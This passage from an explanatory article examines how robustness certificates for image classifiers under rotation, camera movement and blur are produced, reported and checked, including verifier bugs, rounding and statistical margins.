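Cohen and colleagues, who want to verify runway detection for landing aircraft, rule out randomized smoothing because it lacks "the deterministic and sound guarantees we require". Durand and colleagues, two of whom work for the aircraft maker Joby Aviation, also call probabilistic guarantees weaker than formal ones. Small error probabilities add up over many images, so a system that certified 30 images per second at 99.9% confidence could issue up to 108 false certificates per hour on average.

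But higher confidence takes relatively little extra sampling. In the example above, tripling the unanimous votes from 100 to 300 would reduce α from one in a thousand to one in a billion, with the same p. The same camera would then issue about one false certificate per year of continuous operation. A deterministic proof doesn't eliminate the risk of failure either, since the computer that runs the network can fail.

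Tumlin and colleagues regard probabilistic verification as a middle ground between exact methods, which don't scale, and testing, which gives no guarantee. Their own tool gives a probabilistic guarantee that allows exceptions. It samples inputs and uses them to compute a set of outputs. With 99.9% confidence, at least 99.9% of new inputs drawn in the same way give an output inside that set. The remaining 0.1% could include a dangerous input that an attacker could look for. Smoothing doesn't allow such exceptions, because a correct estimate of p covers every angle.

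They use this mode when their deterministic analysis is intractable, and demonstrate it on three queries from the contest's YOLO benchmark. αβ-CROWN proved 66 of that benchmark's 72 queries deterministically, so one deterministic method may solve problems that are intractable for another.

For safety-critical use, the computation needed to vote on every image is probably a stronger objection to smoothing than the small chance of a false certificate. Extra votes can make that chance negligible, but an aircraft or car may not have enough computing power for the voting.

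## Checking what a certificate proves

A successful proof covers one image, one formula for the change, one interpolation rule and one range of parameters. Changing any of these can produce images that the proof doesn't cover. In the half-white image from the first section, bilinear interpolation gives the pixel just above the dividing line a value of 0.56 after a rotation of 2 degrees. Copying the nearest original pixel instead would give it a value of 1. A proof for bilinear interpolation doesn't apply to the image produced this way, even though the angle is the same.

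The centre of rotation also matters, because moving it by half a pixel width in each direction displaces an image rotated by 30 degrees by about 0.37 pixel widths. In April 2026, Durand and colleagues corrected a mistake of this kind in their printed formula for camera roll, which had left out the image centre in two places. Taken literally, the formula would also have shifted the picture by half its width.

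### Certified, wrong or undecided

When a proof fails, the network may still classify the image correctly at every angle. A useful report therefore gives the shares of images that were certified, had a confirmed error, or were left undecided. Durand and colleagues tested three CIFAR-10 networks against camera movement, and the results for two of them show how misleading the certified share can be by itself. The table gives the number of images in each group, out of 100.

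| Camera movement | Base network: certified | Base network: timed out | Wide network: certified | Wide network: timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch, 0 to 5° | 10 | 1 | 5 | 47 |
| Yaw, 0 to 5° | 7 | 1 | 6 | 50 |
| Forward, 0 to 1 m | 21 | 0 | 19 | 33 |

The two networks' results for yaw are almost equally low, but with unlimited verification time and these image bounds, the base network could have reached at most 8%, while the wide network could have reached 56%.

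Leaving out the undecided cases inflates the share of cases proved. In the wildfire study by Refaeli and colleagues, the verifier proved the blur property for 27% of all backgrounds, but for 72% of those it decided.

A counterexample from a complete verifier also needs checking, because it may not be a real rotated image. If the verifier returns the angle along with the image, one can rotate the original by that angle and run the network on the result. The error is real if the network gives the wrong label; otherwise the image remains undecided.

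The share of confirmed errors depends on how thorough the search is. Balunović and colleagues tried 100 random versions of each image. Suppose a network misclassifies an image over 1% of the rotation range, or 0.6 degrees out of 60. The chance that 100 random angles all miss that 1% is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 1,000 angles it falls to 0.004%, and a small classifier can process that many images quickly.

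### What fills the edges

When a camera turns, a strip of the scene comes into view that the original photograph doesn't contain. The program has to fill this strip with something. Durand and colleagues tried five kinds of padding on CIFAR-10, with these certified rates:

| Padding | Yaw from 0 to 2.5° | Yaw from 0 to 5° |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 34% | 7% |
| Grey | 33% | 7% |
| Repeated border pixels | 42% | 8% |
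| Mirrored image | 42% | 9% |
| Continued from the opposite edge | 35% | 7% |

At 2.5 degrees the strip is only about two pixels wide, yet filling it with a mirrored copy of the image instead of black raises the certified rate by eight percentage points. Durand and colleagues explain that stark borders make the images unlike the training data, but they also note that training on CIFAR-10 commonly uses black borders. Another possible cause is that a hard edge makes pixel values change faster as the camera turns, which loosens the image bounds. The results don't separate the two effects. On traffic signs, the certified rate stayed at zero with mirrored padding.

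None of these fillings matches what a turned camera would record. One way to fill the edges with real scenery is to transform a larger photograph and crop the result.

### Denominators and sample size

For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, split into 6-degree pieces, the same 86 proofs appear as two different rates. Cohen and colleagues divide by all 100 test images and report 86%. Balunović and colleagues exclude the two images that the network misclassifies before any rotation, so they divide by 98 and report 87.8%.

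The second rate separates robustness from ordinary accuracy, but it can be higher for a worse network. If the network also misclassified the 12 uncertified images before rotation, the rate would rise from 86 out of 98 to 86 out of 86, or 100%. Giving all three counts (100 tested, 98 correct, 86 certified) lets readers calculate either rate. A third rate, which counts certified pieces of the range instead of certified images, can be far higher.

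Each proof is certain for its own image, but the rate is only an estimate for other images of the same kind. For a share p of n randomly chosen images, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a fraction p of n images is certified, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.86 and n = 100, this is 6.8 percentage points. With 10,000 images it would be 0.7. The formula is unreliable near 100%. For 98 certified images out of 100, it gives an upper limit of 100.7%. The Wilson interval is a better choice there and gives 93% to 99%. Both calculations assume a random sample, but Cohen and colleagues used the first 100 images of the test set.

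Comparisons on the same images are more reliable than these margins suggest. When Cohen and colleagues reduced the pieces from 6 degrees to 1 degree, they certified all 86 images they had certified before, plus 12 more. For the padding test, Durand and colleagues report only totals, so the net gain of eight images could be eight gained and none lost, or twenty gained and twelve lost. The first would be much stronger evidence that mirrored padding helps.

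### Slope limits that are too low

A sound method provides a guarantee only if its conditions hold. For example, the neighbourhood bound for blur requires the kernel's weights to add up to 1. The program that implements the method can also contain mistakes.

The original PWL code, for example, left out some parameter values when setting its limit on a pixel's slope, until Durand and colleagues added them. Such an omission can make the limit too low. When an image rotates by an angle φ, the source of a pixel ten widths directly above the centre moves sideways at 10 · cos φ pixel widths per radian. Over a range from −30 to 30 degrees, the speed is 8.66 at both ends but 10 in the middle, so a program that checked only the ends would set the limit 13% too low. It might then lower a line too little, leaving it above the pixel's true value at some angle. Over a piece from −3 to 3 degrees, the shortfall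 would be only 0.14%.

Durand and colleagues do not say which values were missing or whether any published bound was wrong. The theorem by Batten and colleagues uses the steepest slope over the whole range, so the omission was only in the program. The new version's bounds were slightly tighter on average, but it also used an extra line per pixel, which could hide any loosening from the corrected limits.

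The April 2026 correction that restored the line's own slope also restored a missing pixel term in the interpolation. Again, Durand and colleagues don't say whether this changed any results. Their earlier tests could easily have missed the missing slope, because they checked the slope limits by densely sampling the pixel's curve, not the line. They had also matched the original program bit for bit before changing it, so their version would have reproduced any mistakes in the original.

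A more direct test is to draw many random angles, compute the rotated pixels and compare them with the final bounds. A single pixel clearly outside its bounds reveals a fault, but finding none doesn't prove that the bounds are sound.

### Faults in network verifiers

Network verifiers have had faults too. At the 2023 verification contest, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every query in a set about vision transformers. No contestant had found a counterexample to any query, so the proofs were hard to dispute, but they later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

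To address this difficulty, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks with known errors for *SoundnessBench*. They trained each network to give a wrong label at chosen points close to certain inputs, and used adversarial training to make it label other nearby points correctly. They then discarded every case in which a strong attack could find an error. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, and the tests exposed bugs in the verifiers αβ-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

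*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* included a version in which every query has a counterexample, so any reported proof probably indicates a bug. These tests change each input value independently, so they can reveal faults in the network verifier but not in the image bounds for a rotation. Checking an individual result with a second verifier that uses separate code gives some protection against bugs.

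### Rounding

Most proofs treat the network as an exact mathematical function, but computers usually run it using 32-bit numbers with about seven significant digits. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that verifiers sound for the exact function, including DeepPoly and a version of CROWN, can certify properties that the network doesn't have when it runs on a computer.

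For ordinary networks, the practical risk from rounding seems small. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested a certifier that ignores rounding in the network, using MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. At the usual limits on pixel noise, an attack found no errors near any certified test image. False certificates appeared only at noise limits between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. After Murray deliberately altered the weights, the MNIST network was still 98.3% accurate, but 24 of its 9,549 certified images had errors within the certified range. Rounding therefore matters most when the weights come from someone the user doesn't trust. These tests used pixel noise and a different type of certifier, so they give only indirect evidence about rotation.

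A verifier that allows for rounding can also lose many proofs. In 32-bit arithmetic, one from the DeepPoly family lost most of its certificates on most of the networks Murray tested.

Saving an image to a file can introduce a much larger rounding error. The usual 8-bit format stores each pixel as a multiple of 1/255, so rounding can change a pixel's value by almost 0.002. FGV's pixel intervals for CIFAR-10 rotations were less than 0.0002 wide, so a rotated image saved in this format can fall outside them. Widening every bound by 0.002 would cover the saved image, but some proofs might then fail.

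### A learned network in place of the real blur

Refaeli and colleagues found that, on the data they checked, their learned network differed from the manufacturer's blur simulation by less than the sensor's noise. But these measurements don't limit the error at points between those tested. Even a small error could matter, because the proof doesn't account for noise, and a slight change could move a score from just above the alarm threshold to below it.

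Closing the gap would require proving that each of the 25 pixel values stays within some distance η of the simulation's value for all permitted inputs. The verifier could then widen the range of each pixel value in the learned patch by η and repeat the proof for the detector. Refaeli and colleagues leave verifying the blur network to future work. The counterexamples are easier to check, since one can enter the four input values into the manufacturer's simulation and run the detector on the result.

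### A checklist with one example

Aviation regulators have begun to publish guidance on machine learning. Durand and colleagues cite documents from the US and European aviation authorities to explain why they chose a low-criticality runway classifier, but they don't say what either authority requires of a robustness proof.

The checklist below can be used for any reported certified rate. The example is Cohen and colleagues' test of Super-DeepG on MNIST.

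| What to check | MNIST, rotation of up to 30° either way |
|---|---|
| Which images and network? | The first 100 test images; the small convolutional network from the DeepG tests |
| Which formula and range? | Rotation about the image centre, at every angle from −30° to 30° |
| Which interpolation and padding? | Bilinear, with black outside the image |
| How many certified? | 86 with 6° pieces; 98 with 1° pieces |
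| How many confirmed errors? | 2, both misclassified before rotation |
| How many undecided? | 12 with 6° pieces; none with 1° pieces |
| What share of all images? | 86%; 98% |
| What share of correctly classified images? | 87.8%; 100% |
| What 95% range for the share of all images? | 78% to 91%; 93% to 99% |
| Does the proof allow for rounding? | No allowance reported |
| Has separate code confirmed it? | Yes, DeepG certified the same numbers |

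The last entry matters because Super-DeepG takes its slope limits from PWL's code, which was corrected five days before Cohen and colleagues published their paper. DeepG has its own code for slope limits and uses a different network verifier. With 1-degree pieces, DeepG certified the same 98 images.
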